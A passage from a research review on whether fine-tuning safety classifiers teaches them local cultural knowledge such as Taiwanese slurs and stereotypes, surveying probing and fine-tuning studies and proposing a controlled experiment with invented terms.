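| Correct guidelines | 0.373 | 26.7% |
| Guidelines found by a search of the project's own collection | 0.403 | 28.2% |

GPT-4-turbo must often have left out the guidelines it was given, because simply repeating them would have earned a far higher score. It seems to have trouble deciding what kind of response the situation calls for, which none of the prompts specified. The measure may exaggerate the failure, because some queries describe acceptable behaviour, and a good response to these need not mention any norm.

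Retrieval did not help much either, as adding retrieved guidelines raised coverage by only 0.021. Cohere's Command-R and Command-R+, which Yin and colleagues describe as using web-scale retrieval, had coverage of 0.238 and 0.204. Retrieval is harder when the harm is hidden, because the system must first identify what to look up. A search for "Hakka" would probably turn up the stereotype, but the opening message of the cash-machine fraud contains only ordinary words about a billing error, and searching for those might return genuine customer-service pages.

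Kang and colleagues instead supplied false descriptions of the customs. Quiz accuracy fell by 35 to 38 points in three models, which shows that the models used the false descriptions in their answers. Respect scores rose by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' respect does not depend on cultural knowledge. But even a false description identifies the practice as a custom, which may be enough to prompt a more careful tone.

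### Reminding a classifier of local norms

The most relevant experiment for safety classifiers is a small one by Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the Southeast Asian benchmark on which SEA-Guard scored about 60 on cultural prompts. They used three general language models as classifiers, without any safety fine-tuning, and added an instruction to consider the cultural norms of the country in question. The instruction reminded the model that local norms matter but did not describe them. These are the changes in AUPRC on the benchmark's culturally sensitive texts:

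| Model | Prompts, English | Prompts, regional languages | Responses, English | Responses, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 27B (regional) | +3.5 | +7.3 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | −0.6 | −2.7 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o (general) | −0.2 | −1.5 | +2.8 | +0.6 |

Tasawong and colleagues infer that a reminder to consider local norms helps only if the model has learned about the region in pre-training. Without the reminder, SEA-LION scored 64.7 on prompts in the regional languages, and the plain Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 65.3. SEA-LION's extra pre-training on regional text gave it no visible advantage until the reminder was added, which raised its score to 72.0. This would be a clear case of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use by default.

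However, Tasawong and colleagues did not give the same reminder to plain Gemma 3. If Gemma had also gained seven points, regional pre-training could not explain the gain. SEA-LION may simply follow this kind of instruction better than Llama and GPT-4o do.

The losses may also come from how the benchmark labels texts. Four annotators labelled each text, and texts without a clear majority were marked "sensitive". The scoring counts sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive responses as harmful. A model that knows the local norms and follows the reminder will probably give sensitive texts higher harm scores. That would lower its AUPRC on prompts and raise it on responses, as happened with both Llama and GPT-4o. Both models may have had the local knowledge but lost points because they applied a stricter policy than the benchmark's.

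Classifiers that read a written policy could help show whether a model lacks a local fact or knows it but fails to apply it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the academic model DynaGuard both take the operator's rules as part of the input, as Llama Guard does with its harm categories. A test of local knowledge has to supply the rule and the fact separately.

For the Hakka insult, the first version of the policy could tell the classifier to flag remarks that rely on ethnic stereotypes. A second version would add that some people in Taiwan stereotype the Hakka as stingy. If the classifier flags the insult under the first version, it had that fact and needed only the rule. If it flags the insult only under the second, it either lacked the fact or failed to recall it, and asking about the stereotype directly would help tell which. Harmless remarks about Hakka food would again serve as the control.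 There appears to be no published test of this kind on local slang or stereotypes, although it needs no training and a developer could run it in an afternoon.

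## What measurements inside the network show

A model can have knowledge that its quiz answers don't reveal. Researchers can look for it more directly in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. If a base model's activations already separate insults about Hakka people from harmless remarks, fine-tuning only has to make use of that distinction. If the separation appears only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have added knowledge.

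### Linear probes

Researchers usually use a linear probe, a classifier they train on a model's activations without changing the model. To test for the stereotype that Hakka people are stingy, they could run several hundred sentences through the base model, half of them insults based on the stereotype and half harmless remarks about Hakka people. They would record the activations at one layer and train a probe with the same form as a classifier's harm score to distinguish the insults from the harmless remarks. If the probe does well on new sentences, that layer contains information that a linear readout could use.

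A successful probe does not prove that the model uses a distinction, or even that the model computes it. The probe may have learned the distinction from its own training labels. With 4,096 activations per text, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, including a random one. Testing on new sentences shows whether the probe has only memorised sentences, but a probe that passes may still have memorised individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that seems to recognise parts of speech but has only learned that "walk" goes with "verb".

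Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with meaning or grammar, so the second probe's accuracy shows how far memorising words can go. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

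$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a probe for the Hakka stereotype is 90% accurate. That is weak evidence that the base model represents the stereotype if the control probe reaches 85%, but much stronger evidence if the control probe reaches only 55%.

Selectivity is harder to compare between models because control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the model's weights were random. A Taiwanese base model might represent local words more distinctly than a global model does, which would make it easier for a probe to memorise random labels and so lower the Taiwanese model's selectivity.

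Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that such probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well. A probe for local knowledge therefore needs harmless sentences that use the same words as the insults for comparison.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe for a stereotype shows only that a linear classifier could not find it at the chosen point in the network. The model might still encode the stereotype in another layer or in a more complicated form.

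### Pre-training with and without toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, used probes to test how pre-training data affects a model's representation of toxicity. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, the collection of web pages that Longpre and colleagues had filtered. They added from 0% to 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

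They then trained a separate probe on each attention head (a unit within an attention layer) to distinguish toxic from harmless texts in ToxiGen. They used 8,960 examples and held back a fifth of them for testing. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

That gain is small, but the average includes many heads that may have little to do with toxicity. The model trained on 4chan also had more heads with especially high accuracy, and a classifier needs only a few accurate ones. Li and colleagues also tested toxicity detection directly and found that it improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

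Pre-training on relevant text seems to give later training a better starting point. However, C4 already contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot. The model trained with 4chan text also had over a quarter more training data in total, which may account for some of the gain.

A toy experiment suggests how rare material could end up poorly represented. A network with more features to encode than dimensions has to let their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured how entangled a feature $i$ is by its largest overlap with any other:

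$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length one. In one experiment, a tiny network was trained to represent 12 features in four dimensions, with some features rare in the data. The rare features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as they became more common. If a base model's training data contains only a few remarks about Hakka stinginess, the stereotype's direction might similarly overlap with the directions for haggling or Taiwanese food. A readout that flagged the insult would then also raise the scores of harmless remarks on those subjects.

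The same later training also had more effect on models that had read more toxic text. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for what the models wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts:

| Pre-training data | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The model with 4chan text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after either kind of training. Fine-tuning achieved more where the base model had a better grasp of the subject, which fits the weak claim if the same holds for classifiers. But avoiding toxic language is a different task from recognising it in someone else's text.

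### Undoing the changes that fine-tuning makes

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's answers and its weights. They fine-tuned five Llama models on questions about places, after sorting the facts by how often the pre-trained model could complete them correctly. Training made one pass over the data, as it did for TWGuard. The test used different facts, which they sorted in the same way. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after training on 1,920 examples:

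| How often the base model knew the training facts | Accuracy on facts it never knew | Accuracy on facts it knew up to a quarter of the time | Average over all five groups of test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.8% | 16.1% | 45.5% |
| Up to a quarter of the time | 1.0% | 40.1% | 52.7% |
| A quarter to half | 0.8% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Half to three quarters | 0.6% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| More than three quarters | 0.6% | 24.3% | 53.9% |

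Accuracy on facts the base model never knew stayed near zero, but those facts were not in the training data, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning cannot teach facts. Accuracy on barely known facts reached 40.1% after training on other barely known facts, compared with 24.3% after training on well-known facts. Fine-tuning evidently helped the model retrieve what it had already partly learned, as Gekhman and colleagues also found.

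More data did not help for long. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples in every group, and with 1,920 it was up to 14% lower. Ye and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the models' probabilities for the first token of each answer before and after fine-tuning. They used a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

The sum covers the ten tokens the fine-tuned model ranks highest, where $p_i$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token $i$ and $p'_i$ is the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It fell as the number of training examples grew from 60 to 240 and then rose, especially when the training facts were unfamiliar. As it rose, accuracy fell on facts the original model had known well.

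They then undid part of the training by resetting the weights that had changed most to their original values. These are the results for the model trained on 1,920 facts it had never known:

| Weights reset | Share of the total change undone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7% |
| 5% | 82% | 49.9% |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 96% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5% |

Undoing 96% of the change raised accuracy by more than ten points, but undoing 99% left the model almost unable to answer. The small remaining changes probably taught it the format of the task, while most of the larger ones damaged its existing knowledge. (The safe amount varied. In two of the models trained on more familiar facts, resetting 40% of the weights was already enough to ruin performance.)

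Accuracy on the training questions also rose after the reset, so the large changes can't have been storing many new facts. This supports the view that fine-tuning adds little knowledge, but a single pass is probably too short for the model to learn many unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model needed up to 50 passes, and resetting its weights at that point might have erased a lot of new knowledge.

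### Where the changes occur

In a layer-by-layer analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that both representations and weights change most near the output. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the size of the weight change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last one.

The last layers change most, but Zhao and colleagues found that training only those layers worked badly on school mathematics, as it had on ToxiGen. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19% for training every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training only the fifth just above the middle gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for training every layer. The size of a change is therefore a poor indicator of its importance, as in the experiment with reset weights.

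They also swapped blocks of layers between the original and fine-tuned models, which should show more directly what each block contributes. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show much about where new knowledge is stored.

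In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) traced individual facts by giving a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one position at a time, to see which ones made the model more likely to call the false statement true. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important positions were nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or higher.

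But fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented the facts. Activations from the original model almost always worked when inserted into the fine-tuned one, while those from the fine-tuned model often failed in the original. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops new ones. This is evidence against the idea that only the readout changes, though the new representations may encode the same facts differently.

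### Toxicity after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of preference training, supports the boundary view more directly. It examined GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and Lee and colleagues searched the model for weight vectors pointing the same way. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

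Lee and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, to make the model favour harmless continuations over toxic ones. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. Small changes elsewhere in the model had shifted its activations so that the toxic vectors were triggered less often. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

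Later work confirmed part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and again found similarities of 0.99 before and after training. But when they changed only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to match their behaviour after DPO, they reproduced just 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. About half the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others towards it. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, note that linear probes can still find harmful directions after this kind of training.

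A model can therefore keep its concept of toxicity and learn to use it differently, as the boundary view predicts for familiar harms. These studies are weaker evidence about unfamiliar harms, because the pre-trained models already represented toxicity well and none of the studies tried to teach them a slur or stereotype they lacked.

### Why small or late changes don't settle the question

Small changes are what we would expect if fine-tuning only moves a boundary, but a new association can also be small. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, and training has to make it produce a new output $v$ for one input $k$. The smallest change that does this is

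$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

If the matrix stretches every input equally, and the new output is as long as the old one but at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is $1 - 1/4096$, or 0.9998. Adding about 40 unrelated associations this way would lower the similarity to 0.99. Real layers don't fit these assumptions exactly, and a fact may involve several layers, but a similarity of 0.99 still leaves room for a few local stereotypes.

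New knowledge can also appear in the last layers. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran the original models but switched to the fine-tuned weights at selected tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Switching at all the other tokens instead left accuracy near zero.

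In Gemma and Llama 3, much of the recall at the last token came from the final quarter of the layers. The feed-forward networks there retrieved the other actor's name, with help from the matrices that pass on the output of attention. A classifier also produces its label at the last token, so it might learn to retrieve a stereotype in the same way. Someone who saw only that the late layers had changed could mistake this new knowledge for a change in the decision boundary.

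A large change in a model's internal representations can also be mistaken for new knowledge. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that can answer questions about an image or point to something in it. Before safety fine-tuning, one model refused harmful questions more often than harmful pointing requests, and its representations of harmful pointing requests were close to those of harmless requests. Fine-tuning moved them a long way towards the region for harmful requests, but the model may only have extended a distinction it already made for questions.

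### Safety classifiers before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have probed a safety classifier for local knowledge before and after fine-tuning. The closest is *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether ordinary further training would damage classifiers' ability to detect general harms such as ransomware and drug synthesis. The study fine-tuned three finished classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers.

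To measure how well a layer separates harmful from harmless prompts, they used a Fisher score. It divides the distance between the average representations of the two groups, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$, by the spread within them, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_h - \mu_b \rVert}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

They also counted how many of 20 harmful prompts each model refused:

| Classifier | Fisher score before | Fisher score after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
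|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.68 | 0.00 | 85% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 0.97 | 1.01 | 35% | 5% |

WildGuard refused far fewer prompts, although its last layer separated the two groups as well as before. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the model used its representations. The result shows how internal measurements can help locate a failure. Granite's result is harder to interpret. Its score was exactly zero and the distance between the two groups was zero, which may mean that the training run or the measurement failed.

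The refusal rates are also a poor measure of classification. Hossain and colleagues searched the outputs for words of refusal, but Llama Guard normally outputs a verdict instead, and it "refused" only one of the 20 prompts even before the extra training. The internal measurements used only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless factual questions, so a classifier could score highly by using topic or phrasing to tell the groups apart, without having learned any local stereotypes.

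## An experiment that would separate the two explanations

Hsu and colleagues could test their hypothesis much better with one more training run, fine-tuning a general Llama 3 model on the same Taiwanese data as Breeze Guard and evaluating it on the same prompts. Neither they nor Chu and colleagues published this comparison.

If the Llama version did as well as Breeze Guard, the case for starting from a local base model would be much weaker. But either a tie or a gap between the two would still have several explanations. The fuller design proposed here adds controls for these, most borrowed from existing studies.

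### The two base models

The right Llama model is Llama 3.1 8B, because the 8-billion-parameter version of Breeze 2, which became Breeze Guard, comes from it. The abstract of *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (Chan-Jan Hsu, Chia-Sheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) refers to the Llama 3.2 family, but the paper specifies that only the 3-billion-parameter version comes from Llama 3.2. The 8-billion-parameter Breeze 2 kept Llama's tokenizer, so it and Llama 3.1 8B split Taiwanese words into the same pieces.

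The two models differ in more than their knowledge of Taiwan. MediaTek continued Llama's pre-training on 898 GB of text, including 131 GB of news, 60 GB of forum discussions and 110 GB of computer code. It then trained the model on images, which also changed the language model's weights, and finally on instructions, images and calls to external software.

Breeze 2's benchmark scores suggest that much of the benefit was general. On TMMLU+, a Traditional Chinese exam with 67 subjects, Breeze 2 scored 46.6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2, a difference of 7.4 points. The difference was almost as large on the English exam MMLU, at 7.2 points (67.0 and 59.8). However, many TMMLU+ subjects have little to do with Taiwan, so the exam could miss a real gain in local knowledge. In a demonstration with the smaller models, Breeze 2 added three real night markets to a passage about Taiwan, while Llama 3.2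 added one real market and two that don't exist.

Both base models should therefore receive the same instruction tuning before the experiment begins. MediaTek could do this most cleanly by going back to its checkpoint from just after the text training. It could then train both that checkpoint and the original Llama on SlimOrca, the 500,000 English examples it used to teach Breeze 2 to follow instructions.

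Adding a third base model would further improve the experiment. This would be Llama 3.1 8B with the same amount of continued pre-training on Chinese text from outside Taiwan, like the worldwide tweets in the Nigerian study. Training it would take the most compute, since the text training for Breeze 2 took 16,620 processor-hours. A team without that much compute can still use the two existing models and rely on the choice of terms to separate local knowledge from general ability.

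### Choosing the terms

The researchers would first collect several hundred Taiwanese slurs, stereotypes, political labels and scam scripts, and test both base models on each before any safety training. Sorting the terms into known and unknown, as Gekhman and colleagues did, requires many attempts per term. If a model gives no correct answers for a term in 100 samples across several wordings of the question, its success rate on that term is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

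The experiment should record and analyze wrong regional meanings separately. Chu and colleagues give the example of *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. A model that has learned only the second meaning needs to replace or restrict a fact, which may be harder or easier than learning a new one.

The results would sort the terms into two useful groups, and the researchers would add a third:

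| Group | Known to Breeze 2 | Known to Llama 3.1 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Yes | Yes | Show differences in general ability or learning speed |
| Gap terms | Yes | No | Test whether fine-tuning can replace local pre-training |
| Invented terms | No | No | Test learning when prior knowledge is impossible |

Each group would have about 50 terms. If the researchers could not find 50 gap terms, it would mean that the two models' local knowledge differs less than the argument for a local base model requires.

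Each invented term needs a meaning. For example, "tamro" could be a slur for people from fishing villages and "belsi" a friendly word for someone who gets up early, though the real test would use invented Chinese words. The two words would swap meanings in half of the runs, so that a word that merely looks or sounds insulting gives no overall advantage. Zhao and colleagues similarly paired each fact with a conflicting one, such as 317 and 305 yellow cards for the same referee.

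Including the invented terms in the first quiz also measures lucky guessing. If Llama guesses the assigned meanings of 4% of the invented terms, a 4% success rate on real slang is no evidence of knowledge.

### Writing the examples

Every term would appear in insults or frauds and in an equal number of harmless uses. Some political labels also have an ordinary meaning that could be used for the harmless examples. "Side-wing", for instance, is an accusation in Taiwanese politics and also a normal word for a flank. For other terms, the harmless examples could be news reports, quotations or questions about the word.

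The test would use terms, not just sentences, that are absent from the training data. Different people would write the training and test sentences, because randomly splitting one pool of sentences, as TWGuard did to make its test set, can put near-copies in both sets.

All classifiers would also receive the same written policy. Hsu and colleagues already have a suitable rule, under which describing or quoting harmful content is benign but endorsing or encouraging it is harmful. The policy must not define any of the terms, because that would supply the missing knowledge.

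Two filters would then remove unsuitable test sentences. The first, adapted from Zhao and colleagues, would keep a sentence only if the model judges it correctly in all five attempts with the term's definition in its prompt. The second would replace the term with a random string and discard the sentence if a classifier can still detect the insult, because the other words then reveal it. This probably happens in many existing tests.

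### Five ways to supply the missing knowledge

The researchers would first train every classifier on the same few thousand examples of general harms, with no local terms, so that it learns the policy and output format. They would then compare five treatments.

The first trains only the readout on the labelled local examples and leaves the rest of the network frozen.

Label-only training uses the same examples but also updates the network. Rationale training adds a written reason that states what the term means. To test whether the meaning matters, rather than just the extra text, some rationales could be equally long but say only that the sentence insults someone.

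In the fourth treatment, the model trains on several hundred varied documents about each term, such as news stories and dictionary entries, and then on the labels. For the invented terms, this creates a small-scale version of a local base model. A second copy of Llama should train on the same number of unrelated documents. Because the two copies are nearly the same except for whether they were trained on documents about terms like "tamro", comparing them isolates the effect of those documents better than comparing Llama with Breeze 2.

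The last treatment puts the term's definition in the prompt and does not update the weights after the general training. It estimates how well the classifier can do when the definition is available, which gives the other treatments a realistic target.

The number of labelled examples per term would vary between 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64. Each run would include all five levels, with ten terms from each group at each level. Over five runs, every term would be assigned to every level. Each run would contain 850 harmful local examples per group, or 2,550 in total, and the same number of harmless ones. These 5,100 local examples are fewer than half of Breeze Guard's 12,000 prompts.

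The experiment takes 40 runs, covering two base models, four treatments that need local training and five rotations. Each run uses less labelled data than TWGuard did.

Varying the number of examples gives a practical measure that existing studies lack. Let $k^*$ be the number of examples per term that Llama needs to match Breeze 2's zero-example performance on the gap terms. If $k^*$ is 4, a country with 2,000 relevant terms needs about 8,000 labelled examples to make up for the missing pre-training. If $k^*$ is 64, it needs about 128,000, and local pre-training starts to look like the better option.

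### Telling a memorised word from a learned meaning

A classifier can score well on new insults by flagging every sentence that contains a trained slur. The tests therefore need to include cases in which that shortcut fails:

| Test | If the classifier memorised the word | If it learned the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| New insult: "My neighbour is such a tamro" | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harmless use: "The museum explains where the word tamro came from" | Flags it | Passes it |
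| Allusion: "Hide your fishing line, she has wet socks" | Passes it | Flags it |
| Question: "Whom does the word tamro insult?" | Answers wrongly | Answers correctly |

The researchers should score the first two tests together, for example by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of insults the classifier flags and the share of harmless uses it passes. A classifier that flags every "tamro" scores 50%, as does one that flags none. Before the tests, the researchers would use separate prompts to set each classifier's threshold so that all the classifiers have the same false positive rate on ordinary harmless text.

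A classifier can pass even the second test without having learned what the slur means, because words like "museum" and "explains" suggest a description. The allusion is harder because it contains neither the slur nor an openly hostile phrase, so a classifier can recognise it as mockery only if it has learned the stereotype. The experiment also needs a matched harmless sentence about somebody else's wet socks and fishing line, in case the classifier has learned to flag the two objects together.

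In the last test, a classifier trained to output only "safe" or "unsafe" may have lost the ability to answer questions, even if its weights now contain the meaning. The researchers could instead give it several definitions and compare the probabilities it assigns to them, which doesn't require it to write an answer. A probe on its internal representations would provide a second check.

### What each view predicts

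All three views predict that Breeze 2 starts ahead on the gap terms and that both models quickly learn to flag the shared ones. The informative results come from what happens as the training data grows:

| Result | Strong claim | Weak claim | Fine-tuning adds knowledge readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's balanced accuracy on gap terms, compared with Breeze 2's | Still as far behind at 64 examples | Partly catches up by 64 examples | Catches up within about 16 examples |
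| Label-only training compared with readout-only, on invented terms | Both flag insults and harmless uses alike | Label-only training does better, mainly on sentences like the training examples | Label-only training does clearly better on all kinds of sentence |
| Allusions to invented terms after rationale training | No better than for held-out terms | Better, but well below the result with a definition in the prompt | Close to the result with a definition in the prompt |
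| Questions about invented terms after rationale training | Wrong | Right mainly in familiar wording | Right in most wordings |
| Benefit of reading documents before the labels | Large at every number of examples | Large with few examples, smaller with many | Small compared with rationale training |

The researchers should set numerical thresholds for "partly" and "close to" before they see any results. Otherwise almost any curve could count as support for the weak claim, which lies between the other two.

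Shared and invented terms help interpret the first row. If Breeze 2 also learns invented terms faster than Llama, that advantage can't come from having read about them. Breeze 2 may be better at Chinese or at learning from examples in general. Its lead on the gap terms would count as an effect of local knowledge only if it exceeded this general advantage.

The results could also differ between treatments. For example, label-only training might fail on allusions while rationale training succeeds. That would refute the strong claim about safety fine-tuning in general, but the claim could still hold for classifiers trained only on labels. Hsu and colleagues trained Breeze Guard on both kinds of example, so this narrower claim would not apply to their own classifier.

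### How many test items are needed

Suppose that one group of terms has a recall of 0.70 and another has 0.85. A study should have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, conventionally 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two independent groups, the number of harmful test items in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3375}{0.0225} \approx 118$$

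where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recalls. A slightly more exact formula gives 121, so about 120 is a reasonable target. With only 33 in each group, as in a TS-Bench category, the chance of detecting this difference is about 30%.

That calculation assumes 120 unrelated items, but several sentences about the same slur are not independent. A classifier that has learned the slur will probably get most of them right. If each term has $m$ test sentences and the correlation between results for the same term is $\rho$, the required number of terms is

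$$\text{terms} = \frac{120\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]}{m}$$

With eight sentences per term and a correlation of 0.3, this gives about 47 terms per group, which is why the design has 50. Writing more sentences per term soon stops helping, because even with an unlimited number the researchers would still need 36 terms per group.

Testing both classifiers on the same items reduces the number of items needed, because hard sentences are hard for both. If the two agree on 75% of the items, about 85 independent items are enough instead of 120. However, the main question is whether Llama's shortfall is larger on gap terms than on shared ones, which takes more items to answer. If both models have a recall of 0.85 on the shared terms, each of the four combinations of model and term group needs about 210 items without pairing, or about 130 with it. At eight sentences per term and the same correlation,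 the paired design needs about 50 terms per group.

These figures account for the choice of test items but not the randomness of training. Two runs with the same data can produce different classifiers, so the analysis should also treat the five rotations as separate samples. A pilot study could estimate the correlation within terms and the variation between runs, and 50 terms may be too few.

### When a quiz misses what a model knows

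The gap terms have a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Llama may have learned a Taiwanese slur from a few forum posts and still fail every quiz question about it. If it then recognises the slur after training on four labelled examples, the training will appear to have taught knowledge that the model already had. Researchers call bringing out existing knowledge elicitation, and several recent methods try to distinguish it from teaching.

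Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can already produce within a practical budget. Training that makes those answers more frequent is elicitation, even if they previously appeared only after many samples. Training creates a new capability only when it brings previously unreachable answers within reach. This supports asking each quiz question 100 times, but it also means that "unknown" depends on the budget, since Llama might fail to define a slur in 100 attempts but define it in 10,000.

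The definition also works badly for verdicts. A safety classifier can always output "unsafe", so every improvement in its verdicts would count as elicitation, even if it had learned a word coined after the base model was trained. Researchers would have to apply the definition to the model's explanations of a term instead.

### Counting the information learned

A more promising method measures how much a model learns from its labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine sending the training labels to someone who has the texts and an identical copy of the model. The sender encodes each label using the model's current prediction, and then both copies train on that label. Labels that the model already predicts well take few bits to send, and surprising ones take many. The excess description length, or EDL, is

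$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits required to encode label $y_i$ of text $x_i$ using the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ from just before the model trains on that example. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits per new label after training. If sending 1,000 labels takes 400 bits and the final model encodes new labels at 0.1 bits each, the EDL is 400 − (1,000 × 0.1) = 300 bits.

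If fine-tuning elicits knowledge the base model already has, EDL per example should fall steadily as the training set grows, because the first few labels show the model how to use that knowledge and later ones add little. If fine-tuning has to teach the model many separate facts, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model can't predict new examples well until it has learned enough of those facts.

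The 50 slurs in each group suit this contrast because a model that knows them all needs to learn only the rule "flag slurs", while a model that knows none has to learn each one separately.

Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in Llama, Qwen and other models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill that the target task required. Learning the task then resembled elicitation and took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is evidence that prior knowledge causes the pattern. The treatment with documents followed by labels would repeat this experiment with local terms.

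*Bits That Count* also applies the same measure to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that a single example sometimes unlocked a large share of a model's best performance, and that teaching took orders of magnitude more information. None of these tasks tested whether a model knew a society's slurs or stereotypes.

In the proposed experiment, the shared terms would provide a curve for eliciting existing knowledge of slurs, and the invented terms would provide one for teaching new knowledge. The researchers could then compare the gap terms with both. If Llama's curve for the gap terms falls steadily, like the curve for the shared terms, Llama probably already had some knowledge that the quiz missed. If it resembles the curve for the invented terms, that would suggest Llama lacked the knowledge.

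EDL compares training labels with test labels from the same distribution, so each group of terms needs its own training runs and a test with new sentences about the same terms. Learning the output format can look like learning the task, which is another reason to teach the format beforehand and score only the verdict. Shuffling the labels should bring the EDL close to zero, and if it doesn't, the measurement is faulty.

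A mixed test set would hide the effect. If a slur appears in one of every 1,000 test prompts and learning it saves one bit each time, the average improves by only 0.001 bits per prompt. The experiment therefore has to test the groups separately, with the slurs about equally common.

EDL also can't show whether the model memorised a word or learned its meaning, because it measures only how well the model predicts labels. Donoway and colleagues stress that it is not a measure of knowledge or understanding. The experiment still needs the allusions and quotations to separate memorisation from learned meaning.

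### Restricting the number of trainable weights

Another method limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A change this small has little room for new facts, so a task that improves this much probably draws on knowledge the model already has.

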